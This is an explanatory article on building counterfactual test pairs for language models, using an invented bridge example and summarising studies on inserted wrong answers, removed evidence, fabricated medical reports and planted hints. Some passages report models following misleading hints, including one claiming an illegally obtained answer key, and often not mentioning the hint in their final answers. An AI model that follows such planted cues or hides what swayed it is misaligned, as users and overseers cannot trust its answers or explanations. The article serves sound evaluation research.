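# Counterfactual pairs for language models: building, checking and using them to test and reduce known weaknesses

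## What a counterfactual pair is and what the right answer is after the edit

A counterfactual pair is an input to a language model and an edited version that differs in one chosen condition. Researchers give both versions to the same model and compare the answers. If nothing else changed, any difference between the answers must come from that condition or from chance. The method grew out of research on reading comprehension, where a model has to answer a question from a given passage. Researchers use the pairs to measure particular weaknesses of language models, and some also train models on them to reduce those weaknesses.

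Three edits test for well-known weaknesses. Researchers insert a sentence that names a wrong answer to see whether the model gives that answer merely because the text mentions it. They remove the evidence for the right answer to see whether the model answers anyway. They also pad the input with irrelevant text to see whether length alone makes the model's answers worse.

The *label* of an input is the answer that the dataset's makers recorded as correct. A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the right answer in familiar data without being the reason that answer is right. A model can score well by relying on shortcuts. *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that scored 91% on a reading exercise after seeing only the questions and none of the passages, while the best ordinary model scored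 93%. Accuracy on that exercise is therefore almost no evidence that a model reads the passages, and counterfactual pairs are one way to test whether it does.

### The Harlow bridge

Suppose a model receives the question "In what year did the Harlow bridge open?" together with this document:

> The Harlow bridge carries the coast road over the river Senn. It opened in 1931. Its deck is steel and its towers are granite.

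The label is 1931. The table shows the three edits, and a fourth that changes the year itself.

| Version | What changes in the document | Right response if the model must use only the document |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | 1931 |
| Wrong answer inserted | New last sentence: "A visitor once guessed that it opened in 1948." | 1931 |
| Evidence removed | "It opened in 1931." disappears | The document does not give the year |
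| Padded | Ten new sentences about the road surface, the verges and the cycle path | 1931 |
| Year changed | "It opened in 1931" becomes "It opened in 1948" | 1948 |

A careful test also includes a *control edit*, an edit of the same size and kind that should not matter. For the visitor's guess, it might be "A visitor once guessed that it had cost a fortune." If the model's answer changes as often after that sentence as after the one with 1948 in it, the wrong year did not cause the changes.

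The bridge is invented, so a model cannot know the year from its training and has to get it from the document. With the Sydney Harbour Bridge, which opened in 1932, a right answer might come from the document or from memory, and the answer alone does not show which. Memory measurably influences answers. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, ranked questions about scientific papers by how strongly a small model favoured the original answer without the document. They then edited the papers so that each supported a different answer. After a round of further training, the model still gave the original answer to 17% of questions in the quarter where its earlier preference was weakest and 49% in the quarter where it was strongest, counting only questions it had answered correctly from the original paper.

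### When an edit has misled a model

Levy, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2023), in *Guiding LLM to Fool Itself*, put the condition for being misled into three lines. Write M(t, q) for the answer that model M gives to question q about text t, A(t, q) for the right answer, and f(t) for the text after the edit. The edit has misled the model if all of these hold:

1. M(t, q) = A(t, q). The model is right on the original.
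2. A(f(t), q) = A(t, q). The edit leaves the right answer as it was.
3. M(f(t), q) ≠ A(f(t), q). The model is wrong on the edited text.

Together the three lines imply that the model's answer changed. In the bridge example, the model first answers 1931. After someone inserts the visitor's guess, 1931 is still right, but the model answers 1948.

Without the first line, a model that could never answer the question would count as misled by every edit. Without the second, a model would count as misled even when it correctly changes its answer because the year in the document changed from 1931 to 1948. Under the third, a model fails if it switches to the wrong year or if it responds to the visitor's guess by calling the year uncertain, because the document still settles the year as firmly as it did before.

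An edit meant to preserve the right answer can fail to do so. Levy and colleagues had GPT-4 edit 600 passages to build their dataset, ShortcutQA, then checked by hand whether the right answer had survived. They kept 490 and discarded the rest, nearly one in five. Automatic scoring would have counted many of the discarded items as failures of the model under test.

The condition also doesn't establish which property of the edit lowered the score. To help separate the possible causes, Levy and colleagues ran control edits in which GPT-4 extended the passage without regard to the question and rephrased the sentence containing the answer while keeping the answer unchanged. GPT-4's F1 score, which measures word overlap with the recorded answer, was 87.4 on unedited passages, 79.2 after the control edits and 69.8 after the edits that used known shortcuts. Nearly half of the drop therefore also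 occurred with edits that didn't target a shortcut, and only the rest can count as evidence about shortcuts.

### How the method developed

Jia and Liang (2017) introduced adversarial sentences for reading comprehension in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. They added one sentence to the end of each Wikipedia paragraph they took from SQuAD, a standard set of questions. Asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, a strong model of the time correctly answered John Elway from the original paragraph. It changed its answer to Jeff Dean when the researchers added a sentence about a quarterback of that name who had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". Across sixteen published models, the average F1 score fell from 75 to 36 when the researchers could pick the most damaging of several sentences. Human readers lost only 3.4 points when the added sentence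 was picked at random.

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to rewrite film reviews so that negative reviews became positive and positive ones negative. The workers had to keep the text coherent, changing only what was necessary. The paper defines spurious features causally, as those that could change without affecting whether the label applies. For example, turning a horror film into a romance does not make the review kinder, even if horror films get worse reviews on average. A recurrent classifier, an older type of model, was 79.3% accurate on the original reviews but only 55.7% accurate on the rewritten ones, where guessing would give about 50%. After training on both sets, it reached 81.7% and 92.0% respectively. Kaushik and colleagues note that Zaidan and colleagues had already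 used removal in 2007, cutting out the passages that annotators marked as reasons for a label and training classifiers to tell the full document from the stripped one.

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) introduced contrast sets. The experts behind ten datasets made small changes to their own test items, typically ones that changed the label. They did this without looking at any model's output, so that the edits would not be fitted to a particular model. About a person-week of work produced some 1,000 good items. Models scored up to 25% lower on them than on the original test sets. The paper also proposed a stricter score, contrast consistency, which gives credit only if the model is right on every version in a set.

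Since then, researchers have used language models for much of the writing. *CORE* (Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) retrieved sentences with the opposite label from a large collection and had GPT-3 work their wording into the original text. A year later, ShortcutQA used GPT-4 to make the edits.

### Edits that keep the answer and edits that change it

Adding Jia and Liang's sentences is a *label-preserving edit*, meaning that the same answer is still correct afterwards. The rewritten reviews are *answer-changing edits* because a different answer becomes correct. Because of this difference, Gardner and colleagues call adversarial examples "almost the methodological opposite of contrast sets".

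The two kinds of edit expose opposite faults. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, call a model fickle if its answer changes when it should not, and obstinate if its answer stays when it should change. Fickleness is the three-line condition above. For obstinacy the last two lines turn over:

1. M(t, q) = A(t, q). The model is right on the original.
2. A(f(t), q) ≠ A(t, q). The edit changes the right answer.
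3. M(f(t), q) = M(t, q). The model gives its old answer anyway.

In one of their examples, two questions from the website Quora both asked for the difference between analog and digital systems, and a model correctly marked them as duplicates. When "difference" was changed to "sameness" in one of the questions, the model still marked them as duplicates, with 97.6% confidence. In the bridge example, an obstinate model is given a text in which the bridge opened in 1948 but still answers 1931. Xu and colleagues call this fault "evidence bypass" when the edit is to a supporting document.

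Names for these weaknesses vary across the literature and can mislead. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), a paper on adversarial examples, uses "sensitivity" to mean fickleness and "invariance" to mean obstinacy. Jia and Liang call the weakness behind their results "overstability", although the models' answers changed and the right answers did not. They use the word for a model's inability to tell a sentence that answers the question from one that shares its words. It is safer to check whether the right answer and the model's answer changed than to rely on the name.

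Label-preserving edits have had more attention. The comparison of adversarial methods by Ho and colleagues lists eleven that keep the label and four that change it. Part of the reason is that label-preserving edits are easier to automate. A program can add a sentence to a paragraph without understanding it, whereas Gardner and colleagues point out that editing an item so that its correct answer changes usually takes a system that can already do the task.

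### The right response after each edit

An inserted sentence keeps the label correct only if it does not contradict the evidence. The visitor's guess meets this requirement, because someone could guess 1948 even if the bridge opened in 1931. So does "The toll house beside it opened in 1948." But if we insert "The Harlow bridge opened in 1948", the document contradicts itself and gives no reason to prefer either date. The label 1931 is then no longer right, and a model should be less certain of it. Jia and Liang built this requirement into their method and had crowd workers remove sentences that broke it. Padding must meet it too. If the padding does not bear on the question, the right answer stays 1931 however long the document grows.

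Removing a fact makes the right answer harder to determine. In the invented world, the bridge still opened in 1931, but a reader can no longer learn this from the document. A model told to use only the document should therefore abstain, that is, answer that the document does not contain enough information. Without that instruction, and with a real bridge, the year from memory is a good answer, and most people who ask would prefer it to a refusal. The right response depends on what the prompt asks for, so whoever builds the pairs has to decide this before recording any labels.

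Removing a sentence can also make a different answer right. Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020), in *Semantics Altering Modifications for Evaluating Comprehension in Machine Reading*, generated reports of fictional football matches. In one, Naomi Daniel scores from 26 metres and Amanda Collins from 23, and the question asks who scored the farthest goal. If the sentence about Daniel is deleted, the answer becomes Collins. The answer also becomes Collins in another version, which adds one word to say that Daniel "almost" curled the ball in. With both versions, they could tell whether a model failed because of the added word or because it couldn't handle the question or the style of report. A model that answers correctly after the deletion but not after "almost" is added evidently fails because of the word.

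A "fixed label", one kept from the original without checking whether it still applies, can reverse a result. For example, a test might ask for the opening years of 100 real bridges, with the year removed from every document and an instruction to use only the document. One model abstains all 100 times, while another ignores the instruction and gives the right year from memory 90 times. The first model scores 0% and the second 90% against the original labels, but if abstaining is counted as the right response, the first scores 100% and the second at most 10%. Training on the fixed labels will teach a model to answer without evidence, even as its score on those labels improves.

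Xu and colleagues treat abstention as correct after they delete the necessary evidence. The small model they studied abstained in 22.0% of these cases before further training and in 14.4% after. If the labels had stayed fixed after the deletion, every case in which the model repeated the original answer would have counted as correct.

### Why answer-preserving tests need partners

Inserting a wrong answer or adding padding leaves the right answer unchanged, so neither edit can reveal that a model ignores the document. A program that takes its answers from a stored list and never reads the document would give the same answers after these edits, or after every sentence was paraphrased. It would look perfectly robust on a test made only of such edits, but it would fail every time an edit changed the right answer, for example by changing the year that a question asks for.

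Using an invented bridge gives some protection against answers from memory, since a model that has never seen the bridge mentioned cannot answer the original question without reading the passage. This protection ends once the pairs have been in the training data, because a model can learn to associate the Harlow question with 1931 as easily as it can learn to look for the sentence that states the year.

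Researchers first found the problem in image classifiers. Jacobsen (2019) reported in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that classifiers trained to withstand small label-preserving changes were more vulnerable than ordinary classifiers to changes that altered the true label. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in text. They trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on sentence pairs with words randomly swapped for near-synonyms, then attacked them by swapping in synonyms, which mostly keep the label, and antonyms, which mostly change it.

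| Model | Synonym attacks that succeeded, before and after training | Antonym attacks that succeeded, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 36% → 11% | 56% → 63% |
| RoBERTa | 31% → 10% | 56% → 67% |

Anyone who looked only at the synonym column would have reported a large gain in robustness. BERT's accuracy on unedited examples hardly changed, so it would not have revealed the problem either. The antonym figures are approximate because, as the authors concede, an antonym does not always change the relation between two sentences. But they used the same attack before and after, so this imprecision is unlikely to explain the rise.

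Those were small classifiers, but Xu and colleagues found a similar split in a generative model with four billion parameters. They trained it by on-policy distillation, a common technique in which a small model writes its own answers and a larger one supplies the word-by-word probabilities the small model should have used. Accuracy rose from 49.0% to 52.4% on the original papers and from 48.7% to 51.9% on paraphrased ones. Most of the gain remained after irrelevant insertions. On papers edited to support a different answer, accuracy fell from 44.5% to 39.2%, and the model kept 35.8% of its originally correct answers after such an edit, up from 20.1%. The first three tests suggested that the model had become better at reading the papers, but the answer-changing edits and the deletions showed that it had come to depend less on what it read. Training has a similar problem, because data with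 only one document per question cannot distinguish a model that uses the document from one that does not.

Answer-changing edits also miss some weaknesses. A model that returns the first year in the text gets the Harlow question right both before and after 1931 is changed to 1948. But if the visitor's guess is put at the start of the document, the same model answers 1948 when it should answer 1931. A test set needs both kinds of edit, preferably on the same questions, so that any difference in results can't be due to one half having easier questions.

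### Should a model follow an edited document at all?

All of this assumes that a model should follow the document. That assumption is questionable when the document is false, especially in medicine. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, took 203 clinical questions, and the trial reports that answer them, from expert reviews. Each question asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same under one treatment than under another. They replaced the treatment, in both the question and the reports, with a made-up word, a real but unsuitable medical treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic or illicit substance such as mustard gas or heroin. The edited reports then described careful trials in which, for example, heroin improved the patients' health.

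Nine models overwhelmingly accepted the reports. They were more likely to choose "uncertain" for the absurd treatments when the reports were absent; with the reports, they answered much as they had for the real drugs. A prompt that urged scepticism helped a little, but every model's average rate of "uncertain" was still less than 13 percentage points higher for the absurd treatments than for the real ones. Warnings in the prompt about implausible evidence did not solve the problem either. In up to 80% of responses to the toxic substances, the written reasoning showed no hesitation. Some models explained the absurdity away; one suggested that a SIM card might be some flat, absorbable material. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may well differ for current ones, but the question of what a model *should* do is the same.

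Whether the edit in the heroin item changes the right answer depends on the task. If the task is to state what the trials report, replacing the drug is a label-preserving edit, and a model that answers "higher" both times is right. If the task is to advise a patient, the edit is answer-changing, and the right response to the second version is to reject the evidence. The documents are the same for both tasks, so only the instruction can determine which label is right. The pair must therefore include the instruction, with identical wording in both versions that is clear enough for two people to derive the same label from it.

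The template that Mo and colleagues quote for their questions begins "Given these studies", which a reader could fairly take as a request to report what the studies found. This partly excuses the models for accepting false context under the plain prompt. It excuses them much less under the sceptical prompt, which asked for doubt that the models mostly did not express. Mo and colleagues do not prescribe how models should treat every false context, and they say that people usually want models to follow the context. Xu and colleagues, whose training method rewards a model for following edited papers, warn that such compliance is not a universal test of whether a model is trustworthy.

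A builder can avoid much of the conflict by choosing facts like the Harlow bridge, where nothing the model has memorized contradicts the document and a wrong year harms nobody. When the subject makes the conflict unavoidable, a two-part label works better than a single answer. A model that replies "these reports show a benefit, but heroin is not a treatment for this and the reports look corrupted" has read the document correctly and identified the problem with it. A scoring rule that accepts only the word "higher", or only a refusal, would mark one of these as an error.

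## Inserting a sentence that names a wrong answer

The Harlow bridge document gives 1931 as the opening year. Not every way of adding a sentence that names 1948 leaves 1931 as the right answer.

| Sentence added at the end | What it is | Right answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| "The Marlow bridge opened in 1948." | A true fact about something else | 1931 |
| "A professor thinks the answer is 1948." | An opinion with no reason behind it | 1931 |
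| "The Harlow bridge opened in 1948." | A false statement about the bridge in the question | No longer settled |

The Marlow sentence and the professor's opinion are compatible with 1931, because two bridges can open in different years and a professor can be wrong. The false statement creates conflicting evidence, so a model that answers 1948 may have read the document correctly.

A builder can still use the contradictory document as a fair test of how a model handles disagreement between sources. One option is to change the label to "the document gives two dates", which tests whether the model notices the contradiction. The other is to rank the sources in the prompt, for instance by stating that the county register outranks the tourist leaflet. If the register gives 1931, that makes 1931 the right answer again.

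A model that answers 1948 after reading the Marlow sentence or the professor's opinion has probably taken the *answer-naming shortcut*, which means choosing an answer because a sentence names it rather than because the evidence supports it. The Marlow sentence is a *distractor*, text that resembles evidence for the question but does not bear on it. It can mislead a model that matches words without identifying which bridge they describe. The professor's opinion does not resemble evidence about bridges, so if it changes the answer, the cause must be the professor's authority or the mere mention of the year.

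### How Jia and Liang built their distractors

Jia and Liang needed sentences that seemed to answer the question but answered a different one. Their procedure, AddSent, started from the question and not from the passage. This is what it did with "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?":

1. Alter the question. A program replaced nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and names and numbers with words that occur in similar contexts. "ABC" became "NBC" and "domestic" became "foreign".
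2. Invent an answer of the same type. The researchers had defined 26 types of answer and picked one fake answer for each. For this type it was "Central Park".
3. Turn both into a statement. About 50 hand-written grammar rules produced "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have people correct it. Five crowd workers each edited the sentence independently, and three more removed versions that were ungrammatical or contradicted the right answer.

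The same steps could turn the Harlow question into "The Marlow bridge opened in 1948." The first step keeps the label correct, because a statement that answers a different question normally can't contradict the answer to this one. This step fails when the new word means the same as the old one. Jia and Liang checked 100 of one model's failures by hand and found one such case, where the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic".

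They put the new sentence at the end of the paragraph because a sentence inserted in the middle can change what later words refer to. In the Harlow document, if "The Marlow bridge opened in 1948" came just before "It opened in 1931", "it" would seem to mean the Marlow bridge, and the document would no longer clearly give the Harlow bridge's opening year.

The models of 2017 copied their answers from the paragraph. When the four main models answered wrongly after an insertion, they copied from the inserted sentence 96.6% of the time. The figure for people was 27.3%, so most of their errors were ordinary mistakes. The size of the drop also depended on how the researchers picked the sentence. The sixteen models averaged an F1 score of 36 when each was tested with whichever approved sentence lowered its score most, but about 47 with one picked at random. Even human readers lost 13.1 points under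 the harsher method, though a random sentence hardly affected them. Picking the worst of several attempts lowers anyone's score, so it is better to choose the sentences before testing any model.

The distractors also misled models less often when the question was short. For one model, 32.7% of the questions it still answered correctly had eight words or fewer, against 11.8% of those it got wrong. A distractor made by changing one word of a short question has few other words in common with it. A builder who compares two sets of distractors should therefore check that both share about as many words with their questions.

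Levy and colleagues later gave the same job to GPT-4. They asked it to write a sentence answering a question similar to the real one but with one major difference, and a program checked that the sentence did not contain the real answer. GPT-4 also wrote longer versions, and when the researchers searched for the most misleading version, they selected a longer one 70% of the time. Whether the distractor came at the beginning or the end of the passage made little difference.

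Irrelevant clauses in arithmetic problems work the same way. For example, a baker makes 40 loaves on Monday and 30 on Tuesday, and the added clause is that five of Tuesday's loaves have seeds on top. She has 70 loaves to sell with or without the seeds, but a model that uses every number may subtract five and answer 65. Levy and colleagues mention a 2023 study by Shi and colleagues of irrelevant context in arithmetic. The test sets GSM-IC and GSM-NoOp consist of school math problems with irrelevant information added.

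A model that answers 65 has to calculate it, because the clause about seeds doesn't contain that number. Its mistake is to use a number merely because it appears in the problem, which is slightly different from giving an answer because a sentence names it. Adding "A neighbour guesses that she has 65" would test the second mistake on the same problem. A set of such problems also needs paired versions in which the clause about five loaves changes the answer. If five of Tuesday's loaves are burnt and thrown away, 65 is correct, and a model that has learned to ignore every clause about five loaves will get it wrong.

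### How a dataset can create the shortcut

A dataset can reward the answer-naming shortcut even if nobody inserts a misleading sentence. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) reports finding this during the construction of PrOntoQA, a set of program-generated logic puzzles. Each puzzle contains rules such as "Every cat is a carnivore" and "Every mammal is a vertebrate", and a fact such as "Sally is a cat". The model must then judge whether a further statement is true or false. To do this properly, it has to follow the chain of rules from cat to vertebrate.

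In the first version, the property in the question appeared in exactly one rule. If the question was whether Sally is a vertebrate, the text contained one sentence of the form "Every ... is a vertebrate" or "Every ... is not a vertebrate". The model could answer by finding that sentence and checking it for "not", ignoring which animal the rule was about and every other rule. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of the time, got almost every puzzle right in this version, which would have looked like excellent reasoning.

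Saparov and He repaired the puzzles by adding one distractor sentence at a random place in each. The sentence gave the opposite property to a new, unrelated kind of animal, for example "Every insect is not a vertebrate". The text then contained both "is a vertebrate" and "is not a vertebrate", so the model had to work out which rule applied to Sally. With the distractors, the same model did well on short chains, but its accuracy fell to chance on five-step chains about made-up creatures when the rules appeared in the opposite order from the proof.

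The repair leaves a smaller clue. One published puzzle asks whether Alex is hot, and its text contains "Every dumpus is not hot" and, as the distractor, "Every yumpus is hot". Dumpuses appear in several other rules, but yumpuses appear nowhere else, because the program created them only for the distractor. A model could therefore discard any rule whose subject appears only once and answer correctly without following the chain. Nothing suggests that InstructGPT did this. It got the puzzle wrong because it continued past the dumpus rule and ended at an unrelated property. But a model trained on thousands of such puzzles could learn this shortcut, which a builder can prevent by adding a few more rules about yumpuses.

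### A design with four conditions

The original PrOntoQA puzzles were flawed because their text named only the right answer. A test whose inserted sentences name only wrong answers also needs a control edit, because added text can lower the score without naming any answer. In one experiment, Jia and Liang searched for the ten common words that would lower the score most when added to the end of a paragraph. They did not try to make the words resemble the question or supply an answer. The average score of four models fell from 75.7 to 46.1.

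A fuller design gives the model each question under four conditions. The invented results below are for 100 questions like the one about the Harlow bridge.

| Condition | Sentence added | Right answers | Answers that match the wrong year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sentence | None | 90 | 1 |
| Neutral sentence | "A visitor once guessed that it cost a fortune." | 86 | 2 |
| Wrong answer named | "A visitor once guessed that it opened in 1948." | 60 | 24 |
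| Right answer named | "A visitor once guessed that it opened in 1931." | 97 | 1 |

Adding the neutral sentence reduces the model's right answers by four, which is the effect of any remark by a visitor. Naming the wrong year reduces them by a further 26. This second drop, measured against the neutral sentence, is the effect of naming the wrong year. Someone who compared the wrong-year sentence with no sentence would report a drop of 30 and wrongly attribute all of it to the named year.

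The last column shows where the lost answers went. The wrong year gained 22 answers while the right year lost 26, so the model adopting the visitor's guess accounts for about 85% of the loss. In the rest, the model presumably became less sure and gave some other answer, such as that the document is unclear. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), a study of how arguments move models on moral questions, separates these two outcomes in the same way. It also uses arguments for and against the model's first view, and a control prompt that repeats the model's earlier answer without any argument.

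The sentences with 1931 and 1948 differ only in the year, so comparing them gives the tightest control over wording. The gap here is 37 answers, but this comparison can't separate the harm from the wrong year from the help from the right one. Comparing each with the neutral sentence does, attributing 26 answers to the harm and 11 to the help. Comparing opposite cues is also useful when a model behaves oddly without any cue. In one example from *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b refused a political question when the prompt didn't mention the user's views, but argued the progressive side for a progressive user and the conservative side for a conservative one. Comparing the two cued answers tied the change to the cue more directly than comparing either with the refusal.

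The neutral sentence should match the others in speaker, length, grammar and position. "A visitor once guessed that it cost 1948 pounds" would be a useful fifth condition, because it contains the number without giving it as the opening year. If the model answers 1948 as often after that sentence as after one where the visitor gives 1948 as the opening year, it is repeating a number from the prompt, and the visitor's opinion has little effect on the answer.

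### Why an agreeing cue hides the shortcut

When the inserted sentence names the right answer, a model that follows it gets the same score as a model that ignores it. In the invented results, the model gave 97 right answers when the sentence named the right year, the most in any of the four conditions. Without the other three conditions, that score would look like proof of careful reading, although the model was clearly relying on the visitor for some of those answers.

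In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) measured the size of this effect on 8,627 multiple-choice medical questions. R1-14B, a small reasoning model made by DeepSeek, answered 47% of them correctly with no added sentence. Its accuracy rose to more than 88% when they added a sentence in favour of the right option, and fell to 13% when the sentence simply asserted that a particular wrong option was correct. A benchmark whose questions happened to contain helpful hints would have almost doubled R1-14B's measured accuracy.

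The same thing happens when a cue names a wrong answer that the model was going to give anyway. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports a test of a very small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 100 questions with a cue suggesting an answer. The model switched to the suggested answer on 58 questions, kept a different answer on 5, and had already given the suggested answer without the cue on the other 37. It therefore switched on 58% of all questions, but on 92% of the 63 where it could have switched. The cue also affected the other 37. It sharply reduced the number of written reasoning steps that mattered to the final answer, even where the answer stayed the same.

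In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) insert flawed reasoning into a model's own train of thought. They count a case only if the inserted reasoning supports a different answer from the one the model reached by itself. If it supports the same answer, an unchanged answer could mean that the model followed the insertion or ignored it, and a changed answer probably has some other cause. The paper also reports how many cases meet this rule for each model, which readers need because the rule leaves each model with a different set of questions.

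### Opinions and hints in recent models

Linzmayer and Elhadad's study, from September 2026, is also the most direct comparison of a bare opinion with a false statement. It used five versions of each question: one with no added sentence, two with a bare assertion that a wrong or the right option was correct, and two with a clinical claim supporting the wrong or the right option. The claim for the wrong option was fabricated. The study therefore includes three of the four conditions above, but not the neutral sentence.

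| Model | Year of release | Chose the wrong option after a fabricated claim | Chose it after a bare assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | 2025 | 63% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2025 | 43% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 21% | 49% |

All three models chose these options much less often when no sentence pointed to them, so the lack of a neutral sentence can't explain most of the effect. Bare assertions had a larger effect on every model than fabricated findings did, even though a fabricated finding would, if true, give some reason to change the answer and a bare assertion gives none. This may be partly because the assertion names the option outright, whereas a model has to work out which option a clinical claim supports.

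The effect of an inserted assertion depends heavily on who makes it. An assertion from an authority raised GPT-5.4's choice of the named option by 71 points, one in neutral wording by 53, and one from a patient by only 4. The other two models also gave patients' assertions much less weight. This suggests that the models don't simply repeat whatever answer the text mentions, since the speaker would then hardly matter if the wording were otherwise the same. GPT-5.4 seems to have weighted the assertion by how much the speaker was likely to know. The 53-point rise for neutral wording is harder to defend than the rise for an authority, because nobody in particular vouches for the assertion.

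Opinion cues test the shortcut most cleanly when the input already settles the question. If the document gives 1931 as the year the bridge opened, a professor's hunch about the date adds no evidence. Without a document, an expert's view is real evidence, and an uncertain model has good reason to give it weight.

*Lie to Me* (Young, March 2026) tested twelve open-weight models without documents. It gave them 498 multiple-choice questions, some from ordinary exams and some written by experts at graduate level, and added a line saying that a Stanford professor with expertise in the subject believed a particular wrong answer. The models switched to the professor's answer in 2,034 of 5,976 runs, or 34%. This test also had no neutral sentence for comparison, but the error rate without a hint allows a rough check. The models got about a fifth of the questions wrong without the hint. If those errors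 were spread evenly over the three wrong options, the models would choose the professor's answer about 7% of the time anyway, so the hint must account for most of the 34%.

The effects of the other hints varied widely. Claiming that the answer came from an illegally accessed answer key changed the model's answer in 54% of runs, while claiming that the model had chosen the answer in an earlier conversation did so in 11%, not far above that rough 7%. Averaged over six kinds of hint, Qwen3.5-27B followed the hint 44.6% of the time and MiniMax-M2.5 20.2%. Their accuracy without hints was similar, at 84.6% and 86.8%, so it seems to be a poor guide to how easily a hint will change a model's answer. Young notes that he worded his hints more explicitly than earlier researchers had, which may have raised the rates.

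The effect of a hint also depends on the subject of the question. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) tested three models of four to eight billion parameters. Hints often changed their answers to common-sense questions, but the models frequently ignored hints on algebra problems. A model can check an algebra answer by doing the algebra, but is less able to check an answer when several options sound plausible. A rate measured on one kind of question therefore shouldn't be assumed to hold for another. Hints with the same name aren't necessarily comparable across studies either. "Consistency" hints were the strongest in this study and among the weakest in Young's, because this study made the model explain an answer already written into its own reply, while Young only told the model that it had once given the answer.

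A model's final response seldom shows that it took the shortcut. GPT-5.4 did not mention the bare assertion in 87% of its responses and did not mention the fabricated claim in 52%. Of the responses that did not mention the assertion, 61% still gave the option it named. All three models mentioned the added sentence far more often in the reasoning they wrote before responding. Where a provider hides that reasoning, comparing answers across the conditions is a more reliable way to detect the shortcut.

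### When the wrong answer stands in the model's own reasoning

Many systems save a model's *reasoning trace*, the text in which it works towards an answer before giving it, and reuse it later. If the evidence changes in the meantime, the saved trace names an answer that is now wrong. Li, Shi and Li studied this case in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (October 2026).

The researchers took questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two standard sets, whose answers require facts from more than one paragraph. For each question, they made a second version of the evidence by replacing the answer throughout with another of the same type, such as a different birthplace. They kept a pair only if another model recovered the intended answer from each version, which left 683 pairs from HotpotQA and 417 from MuSiQue. The model under test then wrote one trace from each version. Of these pairs,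 the researchers kept only those in which each trace stated the answer from its own evidence and not the other one.

Li and colleagues then combined each version of the evidence with each trace. In two of the four combinations, the trace agrees with the evidence, and in the other two it states an outdated answer. An outdated trace makes a false statement about the subject of the question, so labeling requires a rule. They count the answer in the current evidence as correct.

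The model received the trace in one of two ways. In *continuation*, the trace appeared after the evidence, where the model normally thinks, and the model had to give its final answer immediately. In a *separate call*, the trace was part of a new user message, followed by the evidence, and the model again answered without further thinking. The table shows how often the answer followed the current evidence when the trace contradicted that evidence.

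| Model | HotpotQA, continuation | HotpotQA, separate call | MuSiQue, continuation | MuSiQue, separate call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.0% | 78.0% | 11.8% | 62.1% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 13.6% | 74.2% | 9.5% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14.1% | 60.1% | 10.7% | 40.7% |

Gemma4-E4B dates from 2026 and the other two from 2025. When the trace agreed with the evidence, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma4-E4B were right 87.7% to 96.7% of the time under both methods, and the methods differed by at most 1.9 points. Someone who tested only with agreeing traces would have concluded that it makes no difference how a system feeds the trace back to the model. Deleting the trace doesn't reveal the problem either, because doing so lowered accuracy by similar amounts under both methods.

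Much of the difference came from the order of the text. When the separate call put the evidence first and the trace last, Gemma4-E4B and Qwen3-14B followed the evidence on HotpotQA 36.4 and 31.3 points less often, respectively. For gpt-oss-20b the drop was only 7.2 points, so most of its gap must come from the trace's placement and the wording of the instructions. A builder should therefore keep an inserted sentence in the same position in every condition, and test more than one position before drawing conclusions about a model.

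Li and colleagues found that telling Qwen3-14B which source to trust did not help on HotpotQA. They left the old trace in the thinking block and added an instruction to check it against the evidence and follow the evidence if the two disagreed. The model still gave the outdated answer 73.6% of the time, compared with 72.2% without the instruction. When they instead let it reason afresh, with the old trace supplied as notes that might be wrong, it followed the evidence 86.6% of the time, close to the 90.2% it had achieved when it first reasoned from the same evidence. The model could therefore use the evidence, but when continuing from the old trace it had no room for new reasoning and mostly repeated the trace's conclusion. The low figures apply to systems that reuse old reasoning in this way, and we can infer much less from them about a model that can think again before it answers.

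Using a separate call does not fully solve the problem for larger models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in 2026, was tested only with a separate call, on a smaller set of HotpotQA questions. It followed the current evidence in 58.4% of conflicts, and in 53.4% when the input also contained irrelevant paragraphs.

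## Removing the evidence for the answer

Unlike inserting a wrong year, removing the evidence takes the right year out of the Harlow bridge document. A model that must use only the document should then abstain. If it still answers 1931, either the answer came from outside the document or the deletion was incomplete. Incomplete deletions are common, so a builder has to rule them out before drawing conclusions about the model.

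### Deleting the whole evidence set

The *evidence set* is all the sentences in the input that together support the right answer, including restatements. Here is a longer version of the bridge document:

> The Harlow bridge carries the coast road over the river Senn. Its deck is steel and its towers are granite. It opened in 1931. The ferry below it closed later that year. In 1981 the town celebrated the fiftieth anniversary of the bridge's opening.

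One sentence states the opening year. The last sentence restates it less directly, because 1981 minus 50 is 1931.

| Sentences deleted | Can a reader still find the year? | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| "It opened in 1931." | Yes, by subtraction | 1931 |
| The anniversary sentence | Yes, the document states it | 1931 |
| Both | No | The document does not give the year |

A builder who deletes only "It opened in 1931" and records abstention as correct will mark a model wrong for working out the opening year by subtracting 50 from 1981. Searching the remaining text for "1931" won't catch the mistake, because the number no longer appears.

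The full procedure has four steps:

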